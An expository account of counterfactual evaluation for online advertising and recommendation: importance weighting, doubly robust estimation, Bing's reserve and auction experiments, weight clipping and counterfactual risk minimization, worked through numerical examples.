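Suppose a system served 1,000 views, showing ad A with probability 0.9 and ad B with probability 0.1. A got 45 clicks and B got 7, but A got more only because it appeared much more often. Dividing each ad's clicks by its probability of being shown estimates how many it would have got if it had always been shown. The estimate is 45/0.9 = 50 clicks for A, or 5 per 100 views, and 7/0.1 = 70 clicks for B, or 7 per 100 views. The system itself got 52.

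The estimate for B is correct on average but imprecise. One more click on B would raise it from 7 to 8 per 100 views. Its standard error is about 2.6 per 100 views, against about 0.7 for A, so the gap of 2 between the ads could easily be due to chance. If B's propensity had been 0.001, the system would have shown it about once, and one click would have given an estimate of 100 clicks per 100 views.

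If B was never shown, its propensity is 0 and the formula gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. No better formula can fix this, because the log would be the same whether everyone would click B or nobody would. Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, called evaluation in this case "hopeless".

They also showed that displaying every ad often is not enough to evaluate a new policy from the log. If two kinds of page are equally common, and an old system always shows ad 0 on the first kind and ad 1 on the second, each ad appears on half of all views. But the log can't be used to predict how a new policy that swaps the ads would perform, because it would be the same whether users always clicked the swapped ads or never did. The old system has to have shown each ad in the contexts where the new policy would show it.

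### Logs without recorded propensities

Most logs before 2010 came from systems that neither randomised nor recorded propensities. Langford and colleagues showed that such a log is still usable if the old system chose its ads without regard to the page or user. Their method replaces the unknown propensity with the number of times each ad appeared. The old system can follow a fixed rule, as long as it shows every ad often enough.

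Langford and colleagues used the idea to measure the position effect on about 20 million records from Content Match, a Yahoo system that places ads on web pages. The average click rate in the second slot was 51% of that in the first, and in the fourth slot it was 27%. When they compared each ad with itself in different slots, the figures rose to 61% and 43%. The simple averages had overstated the effect of position because the system tended to put better ads in better slots. Content Match took account of the page, which breaks the method's condition, so the method does not guarantee that these figures are accurate. Langford and colleagues argued that the worst cases rarely arise in practice, partly because ads run out of budget and force the system to show others.

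*Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* relaxed the condition by using changes in the system over time in place of deliberate exploration. Its method estimates the propensity of an ad on a page from how often the ad appeared there over the whole log. If a system always shows ad A on Monday and always shows ad B on an equally busy Tuesday, neither day contains any randomness, but the two days together resemble a log from a system that chose between the ads by tossing a coin, provided that Monday's users behave like Tuesday's.

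Estimated propensities can be badly wrong when they are small, so the method never divides by less than a threshold τ. With τ = 0.05, no click counts for more than 20. The Bing engineers also capped their weights. The cap makes the method undervalue ads that seldom appeared, but the method rarely overvalues them. Underestimates are safer when a program searches many policies for the highest estimate, because overestimates would tend to make it pick a policy that looked good by chance.

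The test used a month of logs from an advertising company. With τ = 0.05, a policy trained by this method had an estimated click-through rate of 1.32%, against 1.11% for choosing at random among ads that had appeared on the same page. A conventional model, which picked the ad it predicted would get the most clicks, had an estimated rate of zero because it chose ads that had never appeared in that context, where its predictions had no basis. The estimate of zero came from only 8,373 views, and its margin of error extended to 0.71%. The company's own system had a click-through rate of 2.13%. The comparison is unfair to the new policy, whose estimate is deliberately low, but the test does not show that the new policy would have beaten the company's system.

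### The doubly robust estimator

A model that predicts clicks offers another way to evaluate a policy, which is to average the model's predictions for the ads the policy would choose. This direct method has little random error, but it inherits every mistake in the model, and the model is weakest on ads that the old system seldom showed. Importance weighting has the opposite problem. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two by adapting a technique from survey statistics. For each view, their estimator takes the model's prediction for the action that π would choose. If the log contains that action, it adds a correction,

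(*r* − predicted *r*)/*p*

In the two-ad example, suppose the model predicts a 6% click rate for B, and that B, with a propensity of 0.1, appeared 120 times instead of the expected 100. Plain importance weighting still gives 7 clicks per 100 views, because it doesn't use the number of displays. The doubly robust estimator starts from 6 per 100. The model predicts 7.2 clicks in 120 displays and the log has 7, a shortfall of 0.2. Dividing by the propensity makes this 2 clicks in 1,000 views. The estimate is therefore 5.8 per 100, close to B's click rate in the log, 7/120 = 5.8%.

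The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the propensities are correct. When both are slightly wrong, its average error is the product of the two errors. Suppose B's true click rate is 7%, the model overrates it by 1 percentage point, and B's true propensity is 10% lower than the recorded one. The direct method is then off by 1 click per 100 views, importance weighting by 10% of 7, or 0.7, and the doubly robust estimate by 10% of 1, or 0.1.

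Dudík and colleagues tested the doubly robust method on nine public classification datasets, revealing the outcome of only one randomly chosen label per example to imitate a bandit log. Its typical error was lower than that of importance weighting on seven datasets, the same on one and marginally higher on one, so their claim of a uniform improvement is a little strong. The gains were much larger when they used the estimates to train new classifiers. They also estimated the average number of visits to a web portal from a deliberately skewed sample of about 4 million users' records, and the doubly robust estimate had on average 13.6% less error than importance weighting.

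### What exploration costs, and where it fails

Randomised exploration shows some visitors pages that the system would not otherwise have chosen. In the Yahoo data, LinUCB got 1.795 times the clicks of random choice, so a randomly served view got about 44% fewer clicks than a well-chosen one. A site that randomises 1% of its traffic therefore loses about 0.4% of its clicks. Yahoo spread this loss across visitors by randomising page views instead of people, so a visitor who refreshed the page might get the ordinary version. An algorithm like LinUCB wastes fewer views, but it makes no random choices, so its propensities are all 0 or 1 and its logs are harder to reuse for later evaluation than those of epsilon-greedy.

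Large action sets are a harder limit. If the system behind the advertising log above had chosen uniformly at random among its hundreds of thousands of ads, replay would leave about 40 usable views out of 35 million. The problem is worse on pages with several ads, because the action is the whole arrangement. There are more than 5.5 million ways to fill four positions from 50 ads, and a new policy will seldom pick exactly the arrangement in the log. Langford and colleagues avoided this by separating an ad factor from a position factor, as Richardson and colleagues did, so that they could count each ad separately. Craswell and Taylor's search data are evidence against that split, because they fitted the cascade model better. Sculley and colleagues later remarked that bandit algorithms do not always scale to the problems Google faced.

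All the estimators from Yahoo also rely on the isolation assumption, that the outcome of one page view does not affect the others. They treat each user as a fresh draw from a fixed population, whatever the system showed before. Li and colleagues considered this reasonable when the views come from different people, but it is less reasonable when the same people return. A misleading headline may get a click today and drive the reader away next week, but a log of single views records only the click. For the same reason, the estimators miss part of the harm from exploration, since users annoyed by random articles may visit less often, which affects the random and ordinary views alike.

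Pandey and colleagues had encountered a version of this problem in web search. They noted that even the owner of the most popular search engine could not cleanly compare two ranking settings, because the first would have a lasting effect on which pages people visited and linked to.

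## The Bing study: estimating what a different ad system would have done, 2012 and 2013

Replay and importance weighting suited Yahoo's problem of choosing which article to show on each view. An engineer on an ad system often wants to change something further from the user, such as an input to the click model. A new input changes the model's estimates, which change the auction, which changes the page the user sees. In their study of Bing, published in 2012 and in a journal version in 2013, Bottou and colleagues worked out how to estimate the effect of such a change from past data. They began with an example in which the past data are misleading.

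### A correlation that reverses

Bing's click model estimated an ad's click probability without using information about the other ads on the page. An engineer might propose that the model use its estimate for the top mainline ad when estimating the second. To see whether the top ad matters, Bottou and colleagues took pages with at least two mainline ads that Bing had served over three consecutive hours on one slice of traffic. They randomly picked 2,000 pages on which the estimate for the top ad was below 15%, and 2,000 on which it was 15% or more. The table gives the second ad's click-through rate in each group.

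| Estimate for the top ad | All pages | Second ad's estimate low | Second ad's estimate high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% (124 of 2,000) | 5.0% (92 of 1,823) | 18.2% (32 of 176) |
| 15% or more | 7.5% (149 of 2,000) | 4.7% (71 of 1,500) | 15.6% (78 of 500) |

(The rates follow from the counts and differ by up to 0.1 points from the printed ones.)

When the pages were split into two groups by the second ad's own estimate, that ad did worse below a promising top ad in both groups. Over all pages, it did better below a promising top ad, which could mislead an engineer into concluding that popular ads help nearby ads.

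Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In a well-known medical example, a less invasive treatment for kidney stones succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%. Yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive treatment mainly to patients with small stones, who were more likely to recover with either treatment. Stone size was a confounder, meaning that it affected both which treatment patients received and how well they did.

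The likely confounder is what the user wants. Someone who intends to buy something types a query on which every ad gets more clicks. Because the click model uses the query, it also gives every ad a higher estimate. The second ad had a high estimate on 25% of the pages with a promising top ad and on 9% of the others. If both groups of pages had the whole sample's mix of high and low estimates for the second ad, its click rate would be 7.3% with a weak top ad and 6.6% with a promising one.

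A popular top ad therefore seems to take clicks from the ad beneath it, as in the cascade model. The evidence is weak, because the gaps within the two groups, 0.3 and 2.6 percentage points, are smaller than their standard errors of about 0.8 and 3.3 points. Bottou and colleagues also warned that a confounder nobody had thought of might reverse the conclusion again.

Even if the effect is real and the new input makes the click model more accurate, the company could lose money by using it. The new model would lower the estimates for second ads on commercial searches, and some of those ads would no longer meet the reserve. Suppose an ad has a bid of $1 and the reserve is 5 cents. If the old estimate was 5.2% and the new, correct one is 4.8%, the ad drops from the mainline to the sidebar, where perhaps 2% of users click it, and it loses more than half its clicks. Engineers could lower the reserve,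 but the table doesn't show by how much, or how the system would perform afterwards.

Bing could test a change to its ad system with a controlled experiment, or A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the new system and others to the old one. This usually took a couple of months and required a finished version of the new system, and the available traffic limited the number of experiments. Advertisers also could not be split into two groups as cleanly as users, because every auction involves several advertisers at once.

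### Eight equations

Bottou and colleagues used a structural equation model to describe how a page comes about. Each of its eight equations gives one quantity as a function of its direct causes and independent random noise.

| Quantity | Direct causes | Do the engineers know the function? |
|---|---|---|
| Query and its context, *x* | User's intention, *u* | No |
| Eligible ads, *a* | *x* and the advertisers' stock of ads, *v* | Yes |
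| Bids, *b* | *x* and *v* | Yes |
| Scores, *q* (click estimates and reserves) | *x* and *a* | Yes |
| Ad slate, *s* (which ads appear, and where) | *a*, *q* and *b* | Yes |
| Click prices, *c* | *a*, *q* and *b* | Yes |
| Clicks, *y* | *s* and *u* | No |
| Revenue, *z* | *y* and *c* | Yes |

The engineers know six of the functions because they wrote them. They don't know the other two, which describe how users behave. The model has no equation for *u* or *v* and relies on the isolation assumption for both.

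A cause left out of a row is assumed to have no direct effect. For example, clicks do not depend directly on scores or prices, since the user sees neither. Changing the system means rewriting one equation and leaving the others alone, so a new click model replaces only the equation for *q*.

Sometimes the engineers can then rerun the equations on old data. They can calculate how many mainline ads a page would have had under the new model by running the logged queries, ads and bids through the new scoring model and the auction, because they know every function involved. They can't predict clicks this way, because clicks depend on the scores through a function they don't know.

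### Replacing one factor

Importance weighting does not require knowing the unknown function. The eight equations imply that the probability of a complete page record, P(record), is a product of nine factors. One factor is the probability of *u* and *v*. The other eight, one per equation, are each the probability of that equation's quantity given its direct causes in the table. For example, the factor for the scores is P(*q* | *x*, *a*), and the one for the clicks is P(*y* | *s*, *u*).

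Let P* be the corresponding probability under the new click model. The average number of clicks per page under the new model is the sum, over all possible records, of *y* × P*(record). Multiplying and dividing by P(record) turns this into an average of *y* × P*(record)/P(record) over pages that the old system served, and the log contains a sample of exactly those pages. Since the two products differ only in the factor for *q*, everything else in the ratio cancels:

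Estimated clicks per page = (1/*n*) × the sum of *y* × P*(*q* | *x*, *a*) / P(*q* | *x*, *a*) over the *n* logged pages

The factor for how users click cancels, so the engineers need only the logged scores, the click counts, and the probabilities of those scores under the two systems. The formula in the previous section, which divides each reward by its propensity, is the special case in which the new policy always picks one particular action.

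Here too, the log is useful only if the old system acted partly at random, which in this case means its scores varied by chance.

### Clipped weights and two confidence intervals

As with very small propensities, a few pages with very large weights can dominate the average. Bottou and colleagues therefore set a ceiling *R* and changed any weight that reached it to zero. They set *R* to the fifth largest weight in the data, which worked consistently in practice, although the theory requires choosing *R* before looking at the data.

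Dropping pages makes the estimate too low, but the engineers can bound the shortfall. Without clipping, the weights average 1. If the clipped weights average 0.8, then 20% of the time the new system would do something the old system rarely did. If the quantity being estimated always lies between 0 and some maximum *M*, the shortfall is at most 0.2 × *M*.

In a hypothetical case, an old system chooses a low reserve on 10% of pages, a normal one on 89% and a high one on 1%. A new system would choose them on 50%, 30% and 20%, so the weights are 5, about 0.34, and 20. A ceiling of 10 excludes the pages with a high reserve, and the remaining weights average 0.8. If pages with a low reserve get 0.12 clicks on average and pages with a normal one get 0.10, the clipped estimate is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.09 clicks per page. If no page gets more than one click, the true figure is between 0.09 and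 0.29.

Apart from a small allowance for estimating the average weight, the range from 0.09 to 0.29 is what Bottou and colleagues called the inner confidence interval. It measures the uncertainty caused by too little exploration. The outer interval is the margin of error on the 0.09, which is estimated from a finite sample. In this example, that margin is about ±0.011 with 10,000 pages and about ±0.001 with a million.

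If the outer interval is wide, the engineer should collect more data in the same way. More of the same data won't narrow a wide inner interval, so the engineer has to change the randomisation. Here, choosing the high reserve on 5% of pages instead of 1% would reduce its weight to 4, which is below the ceiling, and the gap would close. The clipped estimate remains valid even when the old system never took some action, a case in which Langford and colleagues had called evaluation hopeless, but the inner interval is then wide.

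The usual calculation of the outer interval assumes that the average follows a bell curve, but a few very large weights can make that assumption inaccurate. The paper gives an alternative based on the empirical Bernstein bound, which holds for any distribution with a known range but produces a wider interval.

### Random reserves on 22 million pages

The method's main test estimated how Bing would have performed with all mainline reserves scaled up or down by a constant factor, assuming that users and advertisers did not react to the change.

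Before laying out each page in the test, the system drew a random number *ε* from the standard normal distribution and multiplied all the mainline reserves on that page by

*m* = *ρ* × exp(−*σ*²/2 + *σε*)

The average of *m* is *ρ*, and *σ* controls how much *m* varies. With *ρ* = 1 and *σ* = 0.3, the average reserve did not change, and about 95% of the multipliers lay between 0.52 and 1.74. The test ran for five weeks and covered 22 million result pages. Bing assigned page views to the test at random, regardless of user, to match the isolation assumption.

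The engineers estimated the effect of a different average, such as reserves 18% lower, by weighting each page. The weight was the probability density of the page's multiplier with *ρ* = 0.82, divided by its density with *ρ* = 1. A page with a multiplier of 0.5 therefore counted 3.4 times, one with 0.8 counted 1.2 times, and one with 1.3 counted 0.4 times.

This gave curves, with 95% confidence intervals, for the number of mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page over a range of reserve changes. The inner intervals widened sharply outside the range that the random multipliers had covered. The revenue estimates were the least precise because a few very competitive queries command high prices.

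Bottou and colleagues then checked the curves against live traffic. A second group of pages, equal in size and served over the same weeks, had mainline reserves about 18% lower. Its measured results agreed closely with the estimates. This is strong evidence that the method works for the immediate effects of a moderate change, although the comparison tests only one point, well inside the range the random multipliers explored.

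A third group of pages had no randomisation, so that its effect could be measured. Randomising the reserves caused a small but statistically significant increase in the number of mainline ads per page. Clicks and revenue did not differ significantly, in the case of revenue partly because it is noisy.

The engineers could use the same log to answer questions that nobody had in mind when collecting it. They could estimate how much randomisation the company could accept by changing *σ* in the weights. They could also test whether reserves should depend on the query, because a search for "car insurance" has more advertising potential than one for "common cause principle". To estimate the effect of query-dependent reserves, they could weight each page using the multiplier proposed for its query.

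A third question was what a fixed reserve would do, with no randomness. Weighting can't estimate this directly, because a fixed reserve allows only one multiplier and almost no logged page used exactly that one. If performance varies smoothly with the reserve, the effect of randomisation is roughly proportional to its variance. Doubling the variance then roughly doubles the effect, so subtracting the estimate at the higher variance from twice the estimate at the lower one approximately cancels the effect and leaves the value for a fixed reserve.

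Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, applied this approach to a component of a commercial search engine and described it as running any number of A/B tests offline from the search log. Researchers have since combined counterfactual estimation with live A/B tests. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026), for example, aims to reduce the variance of A/B tests by using the overlap between the policies they compare.

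### Weighting by what the user saw

The weights above depend on the exact multiplier, but a user sees only the page, so the engineers can compare the probabilities of the slate instead of the probabilities of the multiplier. Suppose a page has one eligible ad with a rank-score of 8 cents and a mainline reserve of 6 cents. The ad appears in the mainline whenever the multiplier is below 1.33, which happens 87% of the time with *ρ* = 1 and 96% of the time with *ρ* = 0.82. Every page with the ad in the mainline therefore gets the same weight, 0.96/0.87 or about 1.1, instead of weights that ranged from 0.4 to 3.4 and beyond.

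On a page with no eligible ads, the slate is empty whatever the reserve, so the weight is 1. Basing the weights on slates for the same 22 million pages made the inner intervals much narrower and extended the range of reserves over which the estimates were accurate. The slate alone is not enough to estimate revenue, because the scores also affect prices, so Bottou and colleagues based the revenue weights on the slate and the prices of the clicked ads.

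In general, the weights may depend on any set of quantities that intercepts every causal path from the change to the measurement. The slate is such a set because the causal graph has no arrow from scores to clicks. An engineer who treated the whole system as a black box, with a page's context going in and a reward coming out, could not know this.

The equations also help reduce ordinary noise. The paper includes the doubly robust estimator of Dudík and colleagues, with a click model as the predictor, and a variant for comparing two proposed systems. Clicks per page varied far more over the day than between two versions of Bing's system. Neither version influences the time of day, so the engineers could subtract the clicks expected at each hour from the clicks in the log. They could then apply the weights only to the remainder, which gives a much more precise estimate of the difference between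 the versions.

### Where clipping breaks down

A single random multiplier per page is an easy case. In product recommendation, the random choice may be a whole ranked list, and the old and new systems rarely choose the same list, just as they rarely choose the same page of ads. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem at the advertising company Criteo, where the goal was to detect improvements of about 1%. For one A/B test from production, the ceiling on the weights had to be below about 100 to keep the random error that small, but above 10²³ to do the same for the worst-case bias.

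They then compared estimates whose weights were clipped at 100 with the results of 39 live A/B tests covering a few hundred billion recommendations. The clipped estimates missed 64% of the real improvements, and their correlation with the live results was −0.15 ± 0.35. Clipping reduces the weight of whatever the new system does much more often than the old one, which is where a better system makes its gains.

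One way to correct the clipped estimate is to divide it by the average clipped weight. In the reserve example above, this gives 0.09/0.8 = 0.1125 clicks per page. The correction assumes that the unexplored pages would do as well as the explored ones. Bottou and colleagues had rejected a similar adjustment because it gives wrong answers when the log covers some possibilities poorly. Dividing by the average clipped weight still reduced the share of missed improvements at Criteo to 33%. Making the correction separately for each context reduced it to 16%, and the resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.49 with the live results.

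The objection still holds for the simple version. Gilotte and colleagues give an example in which a new system improves recommendations for registered customers, who are few but click much more than others, and clipping removes mostly those customers' records. The adjusted estimate is 1.8, below the old system's 1.9, although the new system's true value is 2.1. The corrections improve the estimate for typical changes, but they replace a guaranteed bound with a guess about unexplored cases.

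### Tuning the auction

The second Bing experiment used the method to choose settings as well as to evaluate them. An ad may rank highly because the click model overrates it, so Lahaie and McAfee had proposed in 2011 to raise the estimated click probability to a power *α* before multiplying it by the bid. An exponent below 1, which they called a squashing exponent, gives the estimate less weight relative to the bid.

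In the auction from the first section, ad A bid $2.00 with an estimate of 5%, B bid $1.00 with 8%, and C bid $4.00 with 1%. With *α* = 1, the scores are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.04. With *α* = 0.5, they are 0.45, 0.28 and 0.40, so C overtakes B. All the scores are also much larger, so the old reserve of 0.06 would no longer exclude any of the ads. The engineers therefore had to tune the exponent and the reserves together.

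For four weeks, Bing drew the exponent and the reserve multiplier at random on 12 million result pages. Bottou and colleagues divided queries into clusters, each with its own exponent and multiplier, and looked for the settings with the highest estimated value of clicks to advertisers. They did not maximise revenue because that would have favoured settings that only raised prices. They also limited the average number of mainline ads over all clusters, because otherwise the chosen settings might have filled pages with ads that annoyed users. Both choices were meant to avoid bad reactions that the isolation assumption leaves out.

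For one cluster, the paper charts estimates of both quantities. Across settings that changed the number of mainline ads by −6% to +10%, the advertisers' value ranged from 164 to 169 in arbitrary units, a spread of about 3%. Unlike the reserve study, this study had no second group of pages on which to check the chosen settings.

The engineers could instead have replayed the auctions with each exponent and used the click model to simulate the users. Bottou and colleagues thought this unwise because the exponent exists to compensate for errors in the click model. Suppose the model estimates B's click rate at 8% when the true rate is 5%. Simulated users would click B on 8% of its displays, so ranking B highly would look like a good decision, and squashing the estimates would seem to bring little benefit. Importance weighting instead uses real users' clicks.

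Bing's ad engineers later returned to simulation for much of their work. Bayir, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Genie*, describe a system that replays logged auctions through the production code with modified settings and predicts the clicks with a click model. Genie ran more than 10,000 tuning jobs a year. Their main complaint about randomised logs was that other teams kept changing the ad system, and each change made the earlier data less representative. Randomising a completely new policy could also harm users before anyone knew what settings were reasonable.

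A test over five tuning periods in April and May 2018 compared both methods with the results of live A/B tests. For the change in the price per click, the simulation was off by 0.93 percentage points on average and importance weighting by 1.14. The errors were 0.32 and 0.41 for mainline ads, and 0.37 and 0.39 for clicks. The simulation's advantage was largest where the auction code determines the result and very small for clicks, where the simulation relies on the click model.

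The comparison also favoured the simulation, because importance weighting had picked the settings that both methods evaluated. A method that picks the setting with its highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated. When Bayir and colleagues instead estimated the effect from the same days as the live test, importance weighting was slightly better on clicks, at 0.24 against 0.27 for the simulation.

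Bayir and colleagues acknowledged that the simulation works less well for settings far from those in use, because the click model then receives inputs unlike its training data. Their tests don't address the earlier warning against using a click model to judge a correction for that same model.

### Learning from a log without chasing luck

A search for the highest estimate can pick a setting that looks good only by chance because the log barely covers it. Bottou and colleagues therefore maximised the clipped estimate, which is the lower end of the inner interval. This caution suits a program that learns from a finished log and can't collect new data. LinUCB instead adds a bonus for uncertainty, because it can learn from the users it serves next. When the process runs in repeated rounds, the engineers add constraints that keep a minimum of exploration in each, so that the next round has data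 to learn from.

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, turned this caution into a general training rule. "Risk" here means the average loss that a policy would incur, and the rule is to choose the policy that minimises

estimated risk + *λ* × √(variance/*n*)

The first term is an importance-weighted estimate with capped weights. The second term uses the variance of the weighted losses across the *n* records, so the square root in it is roughly the standard error of the estimate. The constant *λ* sets how strongly the rule penalises uncertainty.

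For the two ads from the section on exploration, the log gave estimates of 5 clicks per 100 views for ad A and 7 for ad B, with standard errors of 0.73 and 2.64. Clicks are gains, so the rule subtracts the penalty. With *λ* = 0 it chooses B. With *λ* = 1 the two are almost level, at 4.3 and 4.4. With *λ* = 2 it chooses A, at 3.5 against 1.7, because the estimate for B is so uncertain, though B may well be the better ad.

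The justification is a proof that, with high probability, the true risk of every policy under consideration is below the sum of its estimated risk, a term like the penalty, and a term that shrinks as the log grows. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) notes that for policies with small variance, the gap between the estimate and this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of logged examples, rather than the usual, slower 1/√*n*.

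The losses also need the right scale. Suppose a loss is the number of mistakes, so 0 is perfect. A policy that never takes any of the logged actions gets a weight of zero on every record, so its estimated loss is 0, the best possible score. A learning program would find such policies, which is a small case of reward hacking. Swaminathan and Joachims avoid this by shifting the scale so that the best outcome counts as −1 and the worst as 0. A policy that avoids the logged actions then gets the worst score.

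They built an algorithm called POEM on this rule and tested it on four public datasets in which each example has several correct labels. To imitate the log of a working system, they trained a simple classifier on 5% of the training data and let it pick labels at random according to its probabilities. They recorded only how many labels were wrong, not which ones. The table shows the average number of wrong labels per example on new data, over ten runs. The last column shows the results for a classifier trained on all the correct labels, which a real log would not contain.

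| Dataset | System that produced the log | Importance weighting alone | With the variance penalty (POEM) | Trained on all correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.222 |

POEM beat the system that produced its data by a wide margin on every dataset. Its gain over plain importance weighting was 22% on TMC and 3% or less on the others, and it was statistically significant each time. With a faster training method that updates the policy after every small batch of records, the penalty cut errors by 25% on Scene, 17% on TMC, 11% on LYRL and 2% on Yeast. Most of the improvement over the old system came from the weighting, and how much the penalty added depended on the data and the training method. The users in these tests were simulated, and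 their reactions never changed over time.

POEM learns policies that choose at random, with some choices more probable than others. Swaminathan and Joachims also tried a version that always makes the most probable choice, which did equally well on Scene and better on the other three datasets, with 2.299 errors instead of 2.522 on TMC. A company would gain in the short run by deploying this version, but its log would have no randomness for the next round of learning.

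The POEM experiments measured how much randomness matters by making the system that produced the log less and less random. As long as some randomness remained, POEM improved on the old system, usually by more when the old system was more random. Once the old system was nearly deterministic, POEM could only match the results of always taking that system's most probable choice.

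## The slow loops through users and advertisers in the Bing study

Bottou and colleagues estimated the effects of changes at Bing without accounting for how users and advertisers would react. For example, lower reserves put more ads in the mainline. The estimates count the clicks those ads would have drawn before users grew tired of them and advertisers changed their bids.

The live check of the reserve experiment could not reveal such reactions either. Because Bing randomised page views rather than users, a frequent visitor could see pages from several groups, and any irritation at extra ads would have lowered clicks in all of them. Advertisers also placed a single bid for traffic in all the groups.

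### One page at a time

The Bing model assumes isolation, meaning that one page view does not affect the others. Formally, it treats each page's user intention, *u*, and advertisers' stock of ads, *v*, together as an independent draw from one fixed but unknown probability distribution, so nothing that happens on one page can affect another through *u* or *v*. Bottou and colleagues took the name from thermodynamics, where an isolated system exchanges no mass or energy with its surroundings.

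The assumption is never exactly true. For example, both users and advertisers worry about their budgets towards the end of the month, so pages served at about the same time are related. The more serious problem is that the ads a user sees today affect how they respond to ads later. To represent this, Bottou and colleagues unrolled the loop. They put copies of the page model in a row, one for each page a user sees, and drew arrows from the ads and clicks on one page to the user's intention on the next. A useful ad may make someone more willing to look at ads next time, while landing on a spam site may make them less willing. Similar arrows could run from an advertiser's clicks and costs to its later bids. Since many users see ads from the same advertisers, these arrows join all the pages Bing ever served into one graph.

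Statistical inference depends on repeated trials. If any page Bing serves can affect any later page, Bing's entire history is a single trial. Salganik, Dodds and Watts could start eight music charts from zero and compare them, but Bing had only one advertising market.

Engineers can use trials longer than one page but shorter than the full history. Bottou and colleagues thought it relatively easy to model all the auctions in one user's thirty-minute session, but practically impossible to do so for several weeks. One reason is that, in importance weighting, a session's weight is the product of its pages' weights, and these products quickly become very uneven. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of records by dividing the actual number by the average squared weight. With the reserve experiment's random multipliers and a proposed cut of 18%, single pages keep about 65% of their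 statistical value by this rule. Sessions of ten pages keep about 1.3%, and histories of 100 pages keep about one part in 10¹⁹, so no log would be large enough.

A company can avoid multiplying probability ratios for all the random choices in a user's history by picking one setting at random for each user and keeping it for weeks. The experiment then has to last as long as the reaction it measures. It also works only for users' reactions, because each advertiser bids on pages shown to users with different settings.

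### Stand-ins for long-run satisfaction

Bottou and colleagues could not do without the isolation assumption, so they recommended constantly scrutinizing it. Revenue alone is a poor guide, because a search engine can easily raise it at the expense of users and advertisers. The researchers proposed also measuring quantities such as ad relevance, as judged by human raters, and advertiser surplus, which is what the clicks are worth to advertisers minus what they pay.

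Suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks a day, each worth $1.20 to it, and pays $60 for them. A change to the auction then raises prices by 10% without changing any ads. Revenue rises to $66, the total value of the clicks stays at $120, and the advertiser's surplus falls from $60 to $54. An engineer who looked only at revenue would approve the change, but the smaller surplus is a reason to expect the advertiser to bid less or leave.

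The Bing engineers used the same reasoning to choose what to optimise. They considered clicks per page a very useful measure under the isolation assumption, because more clicks usually benefit both the advertiser and the search engine, whereas more revenue per page often benefits the search engine at the advertiser's expense. They also tuned the auction to maximise the advertisers' value, which increases the total value rather than the publisher's share of it, with a limit on mainline ads that protects users.

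These stand-ins indicate the likely direction of a reaction but not its size. If a change raises revenue by 2% and lowers the relevance ratings by 1%, an engineer still has to guess whether the company will gain or lose over a year. The limit on mainline ads is even cruder because it counts helpful and irritating ads the same way.

### What a bid reveals about the value of a click

Bottou and colleagues also proposed a way to calculate how users and advertisers react, based on the quasi-static process in physics. In such a process, something changes so slowly that the system stays in equilibrium throughout, as when a piston compresses a gas slowly enough for the pressure to remain even. Here the slow change is to a setting *θ* of the ad system, such as a parameter of the click model. They asked how the system would have performed if *θ* had been slightly different and users and advertisers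 had finished adjusting before the data collection began.

They worked this out for advertisers. A bid *b* brings an advertiser an expected number of clicks *Y*(*b*) at a total expected cost *Z*(*b*). If each click is worth *V* to the advertiser, its net gain is

*U*(*b*) = *V* × *Y*(*b*) − *Z*(*b*)

A rational advertiser chooses the bid with the largest net gain, given everyone else's bids. When all advertisers do this at once, none can gain by changing its own bid alone, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium.

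In a single auction, clicks and costs jump when a bid overtakes a rival's. Random noise in the scores smooths out these jumps, so that *Y* and *Z* change gradually with the bid. At the best bid, a tiny increase no longer changes the net gain. Writing *Y*′ and *Z*′ for the rates at which clicks and cost rise with the bid, the condition is

*V* × *Y*′ − *Z*′ = 0, so *V* = *Z*′ / *Y*′

The value of a click equals the cost of getting one more. Suppose a bid of $1.00 brings 100 clicks a day for $60, and a bid of $1.10 would bring 110 clicks for $72. The ten extra clicks cost $12, or $1.20 each. The advertiser would raise its bid if a click were worth clearly more than that and lower it if a click were worth clearly less, so an advertiser content with $1.00 values a click at about $1.20. The extra clicks can cost more than the bid because a higher position also raises the price of the clicks the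 ad would have received anyway.

The paper prints this formula upside down, as *Y*′ / *Z*′. That contradicts its own equilibrium condition, and it would give clicks per dollar (0.83 in the example) instead of dollars per click.

To estimate the two slopes, the engineers need to see what happens at slightly different bids. They can't randomise the bids, because advertisers expect to pay prices based on the bids they entered. But the rank-score is the bid times the estimated click probability, so multiplying the click probability by a random number produces the same page as multiplying the bid by that number.

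Ad B from the first section has a bid of $1.00 and an estimate of 8%, so its score of 8 cents ranks below ad A's 10 cents. A random multiplier of 1.3 raises B's score to 10.4 cents, which puts B on top. If the multiplier applies to the bid, a click on B costs $1.25 (10 cents divided by 8%), which is more than its advertiser agreed to pay. If it applies to the estimate, which becomes 10.4%, a click costs 96 cents. The engineers can charge the advertiser 96 cents and record $1.25 as the price that a bid of $1.30 would have produced.

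They can then estimate the slopes by a form of importance weighting in which pages with high multipliers count positively and pages with low ones count negatively. Because the hypothetical change is tiny, the method avoids the huge ratios that made clipping necessary elsewhere in the study.

The formula cannot estimate how much some advertisers value a click. An advertiser whose bid is too low for its ad to appear generates no data, and one whose ad seldom appears generates too little, although pooling similar advertisers helps. Others bid extremely high to capture every opportunity, trusting the second-price rule to keep the price reasonable. Slightly changing their bids would have no effect, so both slopes are zero and the formula gives 0 divided by 0. The search engine could impose a maximum bid low enough to stop them from winning everything, but an advertiser at that maximum might want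 to bid more, so the formula would give only a lower bound on the value of its clicks.

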